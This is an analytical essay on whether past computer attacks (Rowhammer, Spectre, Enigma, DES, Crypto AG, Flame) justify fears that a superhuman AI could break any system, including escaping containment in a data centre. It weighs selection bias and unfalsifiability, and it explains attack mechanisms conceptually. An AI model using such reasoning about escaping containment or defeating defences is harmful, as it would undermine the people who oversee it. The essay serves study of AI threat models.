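# Does the History of Computer Attacks Overstate What a Superhuman Attacker Could Do?

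## What is the argument from past attacks to superhuman hackers?

Computer security is the practice of making computers do what their owners permit and nothing else, even when someone is working hard to make them do otherwise. The Rutgers course text *Introduction to Computer Security* divides this aim into confidentiality (outsiders cannot read the data), integrity (the machine and its data stay correct) and availability (the service keeps running). Attackers have repeatedly broken systems that their builders believed were safe, using kinds of attack the builders had never considered.

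Some writers on artificial intelligence infer from that history that almost nothing people have built would withstand a superhuman attacker, an AI better at attacking computer systems than the best human teams. They argue that such an AI would find many more surprises of this kind. Their argument matters for many questions, including whether a company could keep a dangerous AI locked inside its own data centre. But it depends on past attacks being a fair sample of what happens when skilled people attack computers, and they may not be.

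### Basic terms

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone make a system do what its owner did not permit. For example, a program might set aside 100 bytes of memory for a user's name but never check the name's length. If someone types 150 bytes, the extra 50 overwrite whatever sits next in memory, which may include the record of where the program should go next. An exploit is a working method or program that uses the flaw. In this example, it would be an overlong name whose last bytes send the program to instructions the attacker chose.

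Programmers call this a buffer overflow. LMU's *Software Security*, a set of course notes, groups it with integer overflows and dangling pointers (references to memory that the program has already released) as low-level attacks on memory. An attack class is a family of attacks that exploit the same kind of weakness, and this one is called memory corruption. New vulnerabilities turn up daily, and engineers patch them one at a time. A new attack class is rarer and more serious, because it can put at risk many systems that nobody had thought to check.

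Some classes of attack use a side channel, meaning information that leaks through physical effects such as timing, power use or sound. For example, a password check that compares letters one by one and stops at the first wrong one takes slightly longer when the first letter is right. An attacker who can measure that difference can work out the first letter, then the second, and so on. Finding an eight-letter lower-case password this way takes at most 8 × 26, or 208, attempts, compared with up to 26⁸, or about 209 billion, without the timing leak.

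The password check in this example gives the correct answer every time. Security technologist Bruce Schneier's definition of a hack in *The Coming AI Hackers* allows for such cases: something a system allows but that is "unintended and unanticipated by its designers". The designers' mistake was in their threat model, which CS 161's *Security Principles*, another course text, defines as a model of who the attacker is and what resources they have. They assumed the attacker could see only "yes" or "no", but the real attacker could also time the check.

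### Rowhammer and Spectre

Two attacks on hardware serve as standard examples in this debate.

Rowhammer is an attack on main memory. A memory chip stores each bit as a small electric charge in a cell, and the cells are arranged in rows. The charge leaks away, so the chip recharges every row, typically every 64 milliseconds. Reading a row requires switching the whole row on, which drains a trace of charge from the rows on either side. If a program reads the same row hundreds of thousands of times between recharges, it can drain a neighbouring cell so far that its bit flips, even though the program never wrote to that neighbouring row and may not have permission to access it. Researchers described the effect publicly in 2014, and within a year engineers at Google had demonstrated an attack that used it to take control of a whole machine. They aimed the flips at the page tables, the operating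 system's record of which program may use which memory. Changing one bit there can give an ordinary program access to memory that belongs to the system itself. To use the method, an attacker must run code on the target, know its hardware and operating system, and get something valuable into the row that flips.

Spectre, which researchers disclosed in January 2018, exploits speculative execution, a technique that makes processors faster. Fetching a value from main memory is slow compared with a processor's other operations. When a program reaches a branch that depends on a value that has not arrived, the processor predicts the more likely path from past runs and continues along it instead of waiting. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results and the program continues correctly, but whatever the processor fetched along the wrong path stays in the cache, a small, fast memory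 close to the processor.

An attacker can read secrets from that trace. Suppose a program checks that a requested position is inside a list before reading from the list. The attacker makes many legitimate requests, so the processor comes to predict that the check will pass. The attacker then requests a position far outside the list, where a secret byte is stored, and the processor reads that byte before the check finishes. If the next instruction uses the byte to pick one of 256 places in a table, the processor loads that place into the cache. When the check fails, the processor discards its work, but the cached copy remains. The attacker then times a read from each of the 256 places, and the number of the fastest one is the value of the secret byte.

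Each attack breaks an assumption that programmers had good reason to make, either that reading one piece of memory leaves the others unchanged or that discarded work has no effects. A program with no mistakes could still leak its secrets, and so could one with a mathematical proof of correctness if the proof relied on the broken assumption. This doesn't show whether anyone has used either attack against real targets.

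### The argument in steps

The proponents mostly argue piecemeal, by example and analogy. Put in order, the reasoning runs like this.

1. New attack classes have kept appearing for as long as people have attacked computers. *(A claim about the historical record.)*
2. Defenders did not foresee them, and that includes defenders who had proofs of security. *(Also a claim about the record.)*
3. Many more attack classes remain undiscovered. *(Mostly a projection from the record, with some support from the way computers are built.)*
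4. A superhuman attacker would find them. *(A claim about AI, on which the record of human attackers bears only indirectly.)*
5. So systems that look secure today are not secure against such an attacker. *(The conclusion.)*

Much of the reasoning about why attackers succeed where accidents do not comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued for two decades that advanced AI threatens human survival. In *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia*, Yudkowsky (2017) asks the reader to picture a program that accepts one kilobyte of input, which allows 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs, or roughly 10²⁴⁰⁰. If 10¹⁰⁰ of them make the program misbehave, a random input has one chance in 10²³⁰⁰ of causing trouble. Trying a billion random inputs a second for the age of the universe would take about 4 × 10²⁶ tries, and the expected number of failures would still be below 10⁻²²⁷³. But someone who understands the program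 can work out one of the bad inputs and enter it on the first day.

Years of trouble-free running are therefore very poor evidence that a system can resist attack, because they show only that accidents do not break it. If skilled people had spent years trying and failing to break it, that would be a different kind of evidence, and the example gives no reason to dismiss it.

The same dialogue explains why defenders miss attacks. On Yudkowsky's account, many programmers can manage "ordinary paranoia", which means imagining attacks and blocking each one, though many others never master it. Asked to protect a file of passwords, these programmers hide it in a guarded part of the disk, then encrypt it, then hide the key somewhere else. They could go on to hide seven keys, but an attacker who finds a way to read the disk directly would get all seven at once. Someone with what Schneier calls the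 security mindset would question the assumption that nobody can read the disk. The better design stores only a one-way hash of each password, a scrambled value that is easy to compute from the password but practically impossible to reverse, so a thief who takes the file still has no password to type in.

Yudkowsky also retells a case from the blog Freedom to Tinker. Companies used to send mail from the made-up address donotreply@donotreply.com, assuming that replies went nowhere. Somebody registered the domain and began to receive whatever came back, including bank statements and site information about military bases in Iraq. The case illustrates well how defenders get surprised, but failing to foresee an attack compromises a system only if its safety depended on that foresight. A designer who hashes passwords does not need to foresee how a thief will reach the file.

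Yudkowsky's companion article, *AI safety mindset*, makes the link to AI explicit. It compares the adversaries of computer security, who search creatively for any flaw, with AI systems that may be smarter than the people guarding against them. The fourth step of the argument depends on this comparison, but Yudkowsky's dialogue limits how far it goes. If a system has no way of misbehaving at all, Yudkowsky writes there, the attacker's greater intelligence does not matter, because "it's not an arm-wrestling contest". Extra intelligence helps an attacker find existing flaws but cannot create new ones.

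The pseudonymous essayist Gwern comes closest to arguing that flaws must, or nearly must, always exist. *On Seeing Through and Unseeing* contrasts two ways of looking at a complicated system. A mathematician strips away details until the system is simple enough to prove correct. A hacker ignores the "passwords" and "permissions" that the designers talk about and looks at the bits, currents and heat that the machine really consists of, much as a burglar cuts through a plasterboard wall beside a heavily locked door. Gwern points out that at some level of detail there are no permissions, only circuits going one way or another, and that backdoors therefore "must exist unless carefully engineered away".

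This part of the case is valuable to the proponents because it does not depend on which attacks people happen to remember, but it is weaker than it first looks. Even if a machine has physical states in which "permission" means nothing, an outsider may not be able to reach one of them or gain anything by doing so. The phrase "unless carefully engineered away" also leaves room for a defender who does the careful engineering. How often defenders manage it is a factual question, and the essay's examples, from locks and card tricks to video games, cannot answer it because they are all cases where defenders did not.

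Other proponents build on the same contrast. They picture the world as a stack of layers, with programs running on operating systems, operating systems running on chips, and people and buildings around the whole. A defender with the mathematician's habits secures each layer assuming the others are secure. The attacks that worry these proponents cross between layers, and may not look like attacks within any one layer. For example, TechSpot reported that a technique called DiskFiltration controls the small arm that moves across a hard drive's platters to make sounds that a nearby microphone can pick up. This can leak passwords and cryptographic keys from a computer with no network connection. An engineer who saw only the odd disk activity, or a guard who saw only the microphone, might not recognize the attack.

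DiskFiltration is a good example of an overlooked route, but it gets secrets out of a machine only if the attacker already controls the machine's software. Someone still has to get the malicious software onto the machine and a microphone close to it. Once a leak of this type is known, defenders can also add it to their threat model and design against it. Proponents answer that defenders can add only the layers of defense they have thought of.

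Proponents make a similar argument about security proofs. They say a proof holds only within its threat model, and a cleverer attacker will go outside that model, as timing attacks did against encryption methods that were secure in theory. Suppose an AI has one guess at a person's password and only a record of their conversations to go on. It will almost certainly fail, and one could prove this under suitable assumptions. Proponents reply that a real attacker would instead break into the machine that holds the password.

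Opponents object that whatever a defender shows to be impossible, someone can always reply that the AI would find another way, even though some tasks really are impossible. This objection seems right. The reply is a prediction that needs evidence, and most of the evidence offered is a list of past occasions when somebody did find another way. The argument about proofs therefore depends largely on the historical record.

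The security professional who writes as elspood has attacked and defended software for a living since September 2000. In *Security Mindset* (2022), elspood describes testing one organisation every year and reporting the same flaw every year. The flaw was cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a website to run a script in another visitor's browser. The organisation kept writing more elaborate filters against the latest attack text, when it should have encoded the site's output so that browsers would never treat it as a script. From two decades of such work, elspood concludes that probably only a few non-trivial programs could have a million-dollar bug bounty, a standing reward for reported flaws, for a year without anyone claiming it.

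That estimate is an experienced person's judgement, not a count. Finding one flaw that earns a payout also falls far short of compromising a whole system. But in the same essay, elspood describes finding scalable ways to make roughly 80 per cent of web application vulnerabilities impossible for a developer to introduce. Buffer overflows, for example, disappeared from web applications once their programmers lost direct access to memory. Because classes of attack sometimes disappear, a projection that counts only new ones will be too high.

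The essay also cites the halting problem as a reason why full formal assurance is out of reach, but this claims too much. The halting problem shows that no single procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop. People can still prove things about a particular program, especially one written with the proof in mind.

The best-known statement of the wider worry is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares. Its sixth chapter is titled "We'd Lose", and the chapter's online supplement calls it "a dicey affair" to counter, contain or keep up with superintelligent AI. The supplement discusses computer security alongside other areas, including technologies that an advanced AI might develop, so the book's case does not depend entirely on the argument from past attacks.

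### What the record has to support

The obvious objection is that people remember successful attacks and forget failed ones. This doesn't change the fact that new attack classes, such as Rowhammer and Spectre, have appeared and surprised capable defenders. But forgetting failures makes the success rate look higher than it was. Fifty remembered breaks could have come from sixty serious attempts or five thousand. The projection that many more classes remain, and that a strong attacker will find one that works on its target, depends on that rate.

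How much it needs depends on the conclusion, and "systems that look secure are not" can mean at least three different things.

The mildest reading of the argument is that a superhuman attacker would breach at least one system. If 1,000 systems each had an independent 0.5 per cent chance of being breached within a year, the chance of at least one breach would be 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰, or a little over 99 per cent, even though an average of 995 systems would remain secure. Real systems share chips and software, so they tend to be breached together or not at all, which makes both many breaches and none likelier than this calculation suggests. A few genuinely surprising past attacks are enough to make this conclusion credible, and hardly anyone disputes it.

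A stronger reading is that most systems will be breached, which in the same example would need an average chance of more than one half. The guess about million-dollar bounties is roughly this kind of claim, since it leaves a few systems unbreached. To support it from history, we would need to know how many systems came under serious attack and what share of them were breached.

The strongest reading is that a superhuman attacker would get into any system named in advance, even the best defended in the world. Some proponents say nearly this, arguing that people could hardly build anything of real complexity that would be safe from a superintelligence. The strongest reading is true only if every such system contains a flaw that the attacker can reach and use. Yudkowsky's remark about arm-wrestling and Gwern's "unless" both show where this condition could fail.

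Which reading matters depends on the threat. A thief willing to rob any bank needs only one weak bank, and a country with thousands of hospitals has to worry about the weakest of them. But an AI trying to get out of a particular data centre needs that data centre to be weak. The answer also depends on how much time the attacker has and where it starts. A system might withstand an attacker on the open internet for a month but be compromised in an afternoon by one that can already run code on it, which is the access Rowhammer requires.

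## Why are successful attacks remembered and failed ones forgotten?

To work out how often attacks succeed, we need to know how many systems skilled people have attacked, including the ones they failed to break. The public record is a poor guide to that number because attackers and journalists report successes far more often than failures. Statisticians call this kind of distortion a selection effect.

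Publishing successes more often than failures could make attacks look far more successful than they are. Suppose, in a hypothetical case, that skilled attackers try 1,000 systems and break 100 of them, a true success rate of 10 per cent. They publish 90 per cent of the breaks but only 1 per cent of the failures. The public record then contains 90 breaks and 9 failures, an apparent success rate of 91 per cent.

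The true odds of a break are 100 to 900, or 1 to 9. Each break is 90 times as likely as each failure to be recorded, so the odds in the record are 90 times higher, or 10 to 1. The ratio of 90 is made up, and the real one may be much smaller. If it were 3, breaks would make up only 25 per cent of the record. But with a ratio of 90, the record looks alarming almost whatever the true success rate is. A true rate of 1 per cent would appear as 48 per cent, and 50 per cent would appear as 99 per cent.

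All 90 published breaks in the example really happened, though. One working attack proves that its class exists, however many failures went unreported. Medicine has a worse problem, because a useless drug will do well in some trials by luck, and it will look effective if its maker publishes only those trials. Other researchers can usually check an exploit by running it. The selection effect therefore distorts the success rate but gives no reason to doubt the breaks themselves. (Attackers also keep some successful breaks secret, which distorts the record in the other direction.)

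### How failures drop out of the record

Failed attacks are hard to write up. A working exploit shows that a chip is vulnerable, but if someone spends six months attacking a chip and gets nowhere, readers can't tell whether the chip is strong or the attacker is weak.

*Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit* (Herley and van Oorschot, 2017) reports that some security researchers complain that their colleagues publish too many attack papers and give them too much weight. It also quotes a 2010 report by JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, which found the field "under-developed in reporting experimental results". Neither complaint is a measure of how many failed attacks go unpublished, but both fit a field where the usual result is a successful attack.

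Researchers' choice of targets would distort the record even if everyone published every result. Researchers with limited time prefer systems they expect to break, which raises the success rate. But they also want their results to matter, and Herley and van Oorschot point out that a break is much more interesting if people believed the system was secure. The ideal target is therefore a well-known system that researchers can break before their money runs out.

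A recent case shows some of these pressures. In July 2026 Anthropic announced that its researchers had used an AI model, Claude Mythos Preview, to find weaknesses in HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and in a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher. Willison (2026) reproduced some of the prompts, in which the researchers told the model to stop changing targets and find something "worth publishing". According to CyberScoop, the company called the two attacks the strongest it had found so far and said neither affected software in use. Publishing the best results is reasonable, but readers who see only those do not learn how many other attempts failed.

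Failed attacks usually go unpublished, but attacks on weakened ciphers are a partial exception. A paper that breaks a weakened version of AES usually implies that the researchers could not break the full version.

One of the prompts also points to a bias in the opposite direction, stating that the models "tend to think it is impossible to solve so they don't try". People do this too. If a system's reputation scares attackers away, some flaws will stay hidden because nobody looked for them, and the lack of published breaks will make the system look stronger than it is.

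Successful attacks also bring more money and attention. A bug bounty pays for finding a flaw, but not for spending a month establishing that there isn't one. The pseudonymous writer lc (2023), in *POC || GTFO culture as partial antidote to alignment wordcelism*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that predictions of disaster raise the importance and expected pay of security researchers. If an attack turns out to be useless in practice, researchers lose a reason to be hired and journalists lose a story. In lc's view, the field also attracts people who already think computer security is a large social problem, so they are easily persuaded that a company's defences are bad.

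Herley has made a similar complaint about estimates of the cost of cybercrime. In a 2017 IEEE interview, *Cormac Herley Rethinks How We Measure Cybercrime’s Impact and Cybersecurity’s Effectiveness*, Herley recalls a survey that put the cost of identity theft at about $47 billion in 2004. Herley thinks the method was so poor that nobody could be confident the figure was correct to within a factor of 100, and is disappointed that people who should know better repeat such numbers. But Herley does not conclude that cybercrime is unimportant. Spammers earn less than $100 million a year worldwide by the better estimates, while the time and effort everyone else spends on spam costs far more.

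These incentives are a reason to check alarming claims, but they don't make the claims false. Software companies have the opposite incentive, since they want customers to think their products are safe.

Nobody notices the large company that doesn't suffer a ransomware attack, lc writes, and people call security standards horrific even though online banking works almost all the time. Some writers call this a reverse survivor bias. Survivorship bias usually means overlooking the failures, as when someone judges investment funds by looking only at the ones that still exist. In computer security, people overlook the survivors instead.

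People also remember correct warnings better than mistaken ones. Suppose an expert issues 20 independent warnings, each with a 10 per cent chance of coming true. On average 2 will come true, and there is an 88 per cent chance that at least one will. If everyone forgets the misses within three years, as lc thinks they do, the expert will probably gain a reputation for foresight. A colleague who correctly dismissed the mistaken warnings gets no credit, because the dismissals look obvious in hindsight, so ambitious forecasters have an incentive to warn about everything that could go wrong.

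This is a reason to give less weight to reputations, including those of people who predict that AI systems will break everything, but we can't use it to work out which of their warnings are wrong.

### Asking for a working attack

The title of lc's post refers to "POC or GTFO", a rule that security researchers use against unsupported warnings. It means, roughly, "show us a working attack or go away". A POC, or proof of concept, is an exploit built to show that an attack is possible, usually in a laboratory. Under this rule, a researcher gets no credit for describing a flaw, however convincingly, until somebody has demonstrated it on a real product or at least on a toy program.

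The rule exists because it is easy to invent attacks that sound right. According to lc, newcomers are often shocked by how many of their attacks "almost" work. They blame bad luck, but the defenders had anticipated those attacks. Researchers who don't understand a system well enough start "seeing ghosts", lc says, using a chess term for attacks that aren't there.

An invented conversation in the post shows how this goes wrong. It concerns fingerd, a 1980s network program that gave out information about a computer's users. A partygoer who has heard a little about buffer overflows warns the programmer that an overlong message might overwrite the program's own code. The programmer promises to be careful and makes the code read-only. Both are satisfied, but they have misunderstood the danger. An attacker does not need to overwrite the code, and years later most of the internet goes down.

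In the second version, the programmer asks for a working attack. The partygoer spends eight weeks building one and discovers that the original idea was wrong. The working attack is an ordinary buffer overflow, in which an overlong password makes the program run instructions hidden in the password. Now that they understand the problem, the two agree to stop the computer from running anything stored in the part of memory that holds such input.

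lc admits that the internet still goes down in this version. The attacker switches to return-oriented programming, which strings together code already in the program and so doesn't need to insert any instructions. The method is real, and Herley and van Oorschot cite it as an example of an attack paper worth publishing, because it overturned the common belief that blocking inserted code would block malicious behaviour. So the demonstration got rid of an imaginary attack and led to a better defence, but it did not reveal the next attack class.

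Critics of lc's argument focus on the fact that a working exploit proves a hole exists, but the lack of one does not prove there are no holes. lc accepts this. A list limited to demonstrated attacks will leave out some that work, although including speculative attacks will add some that don't work.

Critics also say the burden of proof depends on who is making the claim. If someone says a program has a particular flaw, it is fair to ask them to demonstrate it. But if the programmer says there is a 99.99999 per cent chance that the program has no serious flaws, others can doubt it without producing an exploit, because so many similar assurances have been wrong.

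This second reply relies on the historical record, but the selection effect doesn't undermine it. A programmer who is 99.99999 per cent confident should be wrong once in ten million times. If programmers had made a thousand such claims, we would expect 0.0001 failures. A few dozen real failures would show that the confidence was absurd, even if every correct claim went unreported. But we can't tell from such a biased record whether the true failure rate is 5 per cent or 95.

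Defenders don't always wait for a demonstration. The developers of the Firefox browser treat crashes that show signs of memory corruption as security flaws, because attackers have turned many similar crashes into exploits. Cryptographers held a conference on resisting quantum computers in 2006, when the best demonstration of the relevant attack was factoring 15 into 3 and 5. In both cases, people understood how the weakness could lead to a real attack, even though nobody had carried one out. Requiring a demonstration is a good way to decide who deserves credit for a discovery, but a poor way to judge whether a system is safe.

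Nobody can demonstrate an attack that only a superhuman attacker would think of, so a demonstration cannot confirm the argument about superhuman attackers in advance. That doesn't make the argument wrong, but it makes it important to know what evidence could refute it.

### Nobody can observe that a system is secure

*Unfalsifiability of security claims* (Herley, 2016) gives a logical reason why warnings are hard to get rid of. Calling a system secure means claiming that some bad thing will never happen to it. One successful attack disproves that claim, but no number of years without one can prove it, because the attack may still come. Herley has used a six-letter lower-case password at a large online shop for 15 years without trouble, but someone could still guess it tomorrow.

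Suppose an expert says that a system must have a certain defence to be secure. To refute this, we would have to find a secure system without that defence. Many systems lack it, but we can never observe that one of them is secure, so no observation can refute the claim.

Beliefs about threats can therefore only ratchet upward, which Herley summarises as "once we go wrong we stay wrong". A new attack, or just a new idea for one, is a reason to add a defence, but no observation is ever a reason to remove one.

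Passwords are Herley's main example. In the late 1970s the influential researchers Morris and Thompson recommended that passwords include digits and special characters, because users were choosing English words. They also recommended that computers store only hashes of passwords, which, as Herley and van Oorschot point out, made it hard for anyone to see what users chose. For three decades hardly anyone checked whether the rule about special characters worked. When researchers collected the data, they found that the rule did not have the predicted effect. Another study found that when organisations forced people to change their passwords, many of the new ones were easy to guess from the old.

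The ratchet can even produce demands that nobody could meet. Using a different random password for every account is enough to stop a breach of one from affecting the others, and people easily mistake a sufficient measure for a necessary one. Herley cites a calculation for someone with 100 accounts and a 40-bit password for each. They would have to remember 4,000 bits for the passwords and about 525 more for which password goes with which account, which is like memorising the first 1,362 places of pi.

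A claim that nobody can refute may still be true, and Herley says the usual password advice may have some value. The password studies also show that people can correct mistaken beliefs about security if they measure outcomes. But they can't test a claim with no deadline and no stated conditions, such as "someone will eventually break this system," because no failed attack would refute it. They could test the claim that a team of five with an ordinary user's account will break the system within a month.

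Herley gives "a sufficiently motivated attacker" as an example of a condition so loosely defined that nobody could ever show it had been met. "A sufficiently intelligent AI could break into this system" has the same problem. If a powerful AI tries and fails, a proponent can say it was not intelligent enough. To make the claim testable, the proponent would have to specify which AI, which system, what access the AI starts with and how long it has.

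If a company says that its data centre is secure against any superhuman attacker, one break would prove it wrong, but no number of failed attacks would prove it right. Herley's argument doesn't support either side's conclusion, but it does explain why some mistakes are corrected and others aren't. A successful attack will eventually expose the error if defenders wrongly assume that attackers can't do something, but nothing will expose it if they wrongly assume that attackers can. Over time, we should therefore expect people to overestimate attackers, at least if they don't measure outcomes.

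### The suspected backdoor in US elliptic curves

Occasionally somebody manages to test an old suspicion, as happened with the elliptic curves that NIST, the US standards agency, published in 2000. Websites use these curves to prove their identity to browsers, and they have many other uses.

Each curve has an equation of the form y² = x³ + ax + b, and everyone who follows the standard uses the same few curves. The number b comes from the hash of an arbitrary starting value called a seed, which was meant to show that nobody had picked b for a bad reason. But the seeds came from the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic spying agency, which did not say how it had chosen them. If the NSA knew of a rare type of weak curve, it could have tried seeds until one produced such a curve. The curves would then have contained a backdoor, a hidden way in for whoever made them.

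The suspicion had some basis. Cook (2026), in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves*, points out that the NSA did put a backdoor in another standard, a random number generator called Dual_EC_DRBG. Koblitz and Menezes (2015), in *A Riddle Wrapped in an Enigma*, recount a similar accusation from the early 1990s, when supporters of RSA, a rival method, said the NSA had hidden a backdoor in an earlier signature standard.

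Most specialists trusted the curves anyway. Koblitz and Menezes found it implausible that the NSA had exploited a weakness that every outside researcher had missed for more than 15 years. But no number of years without a public break could settle the matter, because the same would be expected if the NSA had kept its secret well. In 2017, the cryptographers Daniel Bernstein and Tanja Lange described how the NSA could have exploited such a weakness if it had been free to choose among about 2⁷⁰ seeds.

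The suspicion was testable because, if the NSA had searched for bad seeds, nobody would find an innocent process that produced them. In 2023 the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda offered $12,288 to anyone who could work out where the seeds came from, or three times as much if the winner gave it to charity. *Bounty to Recover NIST's Elliptic Curve Seeds* (Schneier, 2023) includes a prediction that an answer would be a "devastating blow" to the backdoor theory. So people had said in advance what evidence would count against the theory, which is what Herley asks for.

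The best clue seemed to be a story about Jerry Solinas, a longtime NSA employee. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) recounts that Solinas was said to have made the seeds by hashing a joke along the lines of "Give Bob and Jerry a raise", and then forgotten the exact words. People searched for the phrase without success. *Anthropic’s Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds* (Faridi, 2026) reports that in October 2026 an Anthropic employee gave the problem to an internal version of the company's AI, Claude, without mentioning the story. Claude found the answer in under 30 minutes.

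The seeds came from drand48, not a joke. The NSA had started this ordinary random number generator from the computer's clock. Valsorda (2026) describes the procedure in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* and reports writing a separate program to check it. The NSA's program took 20 bytes at a time from the generator, tried them as a seed, and rejected the seed if the resulting curve did not meet the requirements. For P-256, one of the most widely used curves, the clock read 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997, and the published seed was the 1,842nd that the program tried.

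This left the NSA very little room to cheat. Valsorda supposes that the NSA could have picked any second in 1997 or 1998 and any of the first 16 suitable curves that followed. Two years contain about 63 million seconds, so the NSA would have had about a billion options, or 2³⁰. The method that Bernstein and Lange described needed about a trillion times as many options. With only a billion tries, the NSA could not have counted on finding a weak curve of a type much rarer than one in a billion.

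The procedure yields about twice as many acceptable seeds as NIST published, and nobody has explained why the NSA skipped the others, though Valsorda's estimate allows generously for this. The discovery doesn't rule out a weakness common enough to turn up in a billion tries. The best evidence against such a weakness is still that outside researchers have studied these curves for more than 25 years without finding one.

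Few people fund investigations that may find nothing wrong. One suspicion took 26 years to clear up, though most specialists had never taken it very seriously. Robinson (2026) writes in *A Good Day for Cryptography* that such doubts "chip away at trust", and credits Valsorda and the engineers who funded the prize with wanting an answer for the public.

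## Which successful attacks are missing from the public record?

Intelligence agencies have kept some successful attacks secret for decades, although the NSA turned out not to have rigged the elliptic curves. Unlike academic researchers, who benefit from publishing a break, spies have reason to hide one, because the target would fix the flaw or change the cipher if it found out. So although the public record leaves out most failed attacks, it may also leave out the most skilled attackers' best work.

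### Four secrets that came out

During the Second World War, German forces encrypted much of their radio traffic with Enigma, a machine whose rotors changed the encryption after every letter. The Polish mathematician Marian Rejewski worked out the wiring of the army's rotors in December 1932. Poland shared its methods with Britain and France in July 1939, and codebreakers at Bletchley Park in England read Enigma messages for most of the war. A few accounts came out earlier in Polish and French, but most people first heard of the codebreaking in 1974, about 41 years after Rejewski's discovery, when the former British intelligence officer F. W. Winterbotham published a book about it.

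Rejewski brought new mathematics to the problem, but he also had documents about the machine that a German official had sold to French intelligence. It also helped that operators began each message by encrypting a three-letter setting twice, so the first and fourth letters always stood for the same letter. Later, the British guessed likely phrases, such as the stock wording of weather reports. Enigma never encrypted a letter as itself, so they could slide a guessed phrase along a message and rule out every position where a letter matched. For a 20-letter phrase, a wrong position has about a 46 per cent chance of passing this test, or (25/26)²⁰.

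IBM designed the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher that became a US standard in 1977, with advice from the NSA. In *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*, Coppersmith (1994), one of the designers, disclosed that the IBM team had known by 1974 about a powerful attack called differential cryptanalysis.

DES mixes a message with a secret key in 16 rounds. Unknown key bits enter at every round and make a single message hard to follow, so differential cryptanalysis follows the difference between two messages instead. DES combines message bits with key bits using XOR (written ⊕), which gives 0 if two bits are the same and 1 if they differ. If a and b are matching parts of the two messages and k is the part of the key combined with each, then (a ⊕ k) ⊕ (b ⊕ k) = a ⊕ b, and the key cancels out.

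The cipher then looks up the results in tables called S-boxes, which scramble the difference, but not quite evenly. In Coppersmith's example, one input difference leads to the same output difference for 8 of the 32 possible pairs of inputs. An even spread over the 16 possible output differences would give 2. The attacker strings together likely steps of this kind, has the target encrypt a huge number of chosen pairs, and deduces the key from the pairs whose outputs differ as predicted.

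IBM chose the S-boxes so that no output difference would occur more than 8 times in 32, and arranged the cipher so that an attacker would need many such steps in a row. The best version of the attack therefore needed about 2⁴⁷ chosen messages, which is more than 100 trillion. Coppersmith considers that infeasible because the machine holding the secret key would have to encrypt them all.

After talking to the NSA, IBM kept its reasons for these choices secret. The technique worked against many other ciphers, and the United States would have lost an advantage over other countries if IBM had published it. Outside researchers found some of the ideas in 1988 and published the method in 1990, 16 years after IBM knew of it. Biham and Shamir presented it as a new type of attack in *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems*. They could break DES reduced to 8 rounds in a few minutes on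 a personal computer, and their attack was faster than trying every key for versions with up to 15 of the full 16 rounds. In a later book, *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard*, they added a note that the IBM team had kept quiet for 18 years.

Crypto AG, a Swiss company, sold encryption machines to governments. The National Security Archive (2020), a research institute in Washington, traces American influence over the machines to a 1951 meeting between the company's founder, Boris Hagelin, and the American codebreaker William Friedman. In 1970 the CIA and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, secretly bought the company. According to DW's *How did US and Germany spy on world leaders?*, the agencies rigged the machines so they could read the messages, and more than 120 countries were customers.

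Newspapers printed suspicions in the 1990s, but the full story came out only in February 2020, 50 years after the purchase, when *The intelligence coup of the century* (Miller, 2020) and German and Swiss broadcasters reported it. The Swiss parliament's committee for overseeing the intelligence services (GPDel, 2020) later reported that Swiss intelligence had known since autumn 1993 that foreign agencies owned the company and that it exported weak machines. The Swiss service gathered technical details so that it could read the messages too, and did not expose the scheme.

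The last case is Flame, a spying program that analysts discovered in May 2012, mostly on computers in the Middle East. It spread across local networks by posing as a Windows update, which required a certificate that seemed to come from Microsoft.

The attackers forged one by exploiting MD5, an old hash function. A digital signature is made from a document's hash, so if two documents have the same hash, a signature on one is also valid for the other. Cryptographers call such a pair a collision. In a chosen-prefix collision, the attacker starts with any two documents and adds random-looking data to each until the hashes match. Flame's creators prepared two certificates this way, got an automated Microsoft licensing service to sign the harmless one, and copied the signature to the other.

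The Dutch cryptographer Marc Stevens and colleagues devised this kind of attack in 2007 and released a program for it in June 2009. But Stevens's institute, CWI, announced in 2012 that Flame used a variant nobody had published, and that designing it took "world-class cryptanalysis". The attackers apparently used the variant in February 2010, so it stayed secret for a little over two years.

A fuller reconstruction made the attack look less impressive. Fillinger and Stevens, in *Reverse-engineering of the cryptanalytic attack used in the Flame super-malware*, estimated that each collision took about 40,000 hours on one processor core, or three days on 560 cores. The published method needed about a twenty-seventh as much computation. They agreed that the attackers had expertise but found no sign of techniques better than the public ones.

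The hard part may have been the timing. Sotirov's *Analyzing the MD5 collision in Flame* (2012) explains that the attackers had to predict the certificate's serial number, which depended on the millisecond at which Microsoft's server issued it. Each time they missed, they had to compute another collision. Sotirov also points out that the attackers didn't need a collision on Windows XP, because Microsoft had mistakenly made ordinary licensing certificates valid for signing updates.

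### How many vulnerabilities do attackers keep secret?

One private collection of exploits gives some idea of how common secret attacks are, which famous cases cannot show. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a study for the research organisation RAND, examined 207 exploits for zero-days, which are vulnerabilities unknown to those who could fix them. The exploits dated from 2002 to 2016 and came from a group given the pseudonym BUSBY. Some of the group's researchers had worked for governments, and governments used many of its products.

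Exploits in the collection lasted an average of 6.9 years after BUSBY found the vulnerability. A quarter lasted less than about 18 months, and another quarter more than nine and a half years. In a typical year, outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7 per cent of the vulnerabilities in the collection, and over the full 14 years they found 40 per cent. BUSBY took a median of 22 days to build a working exploit once it had a usable vulnerability.

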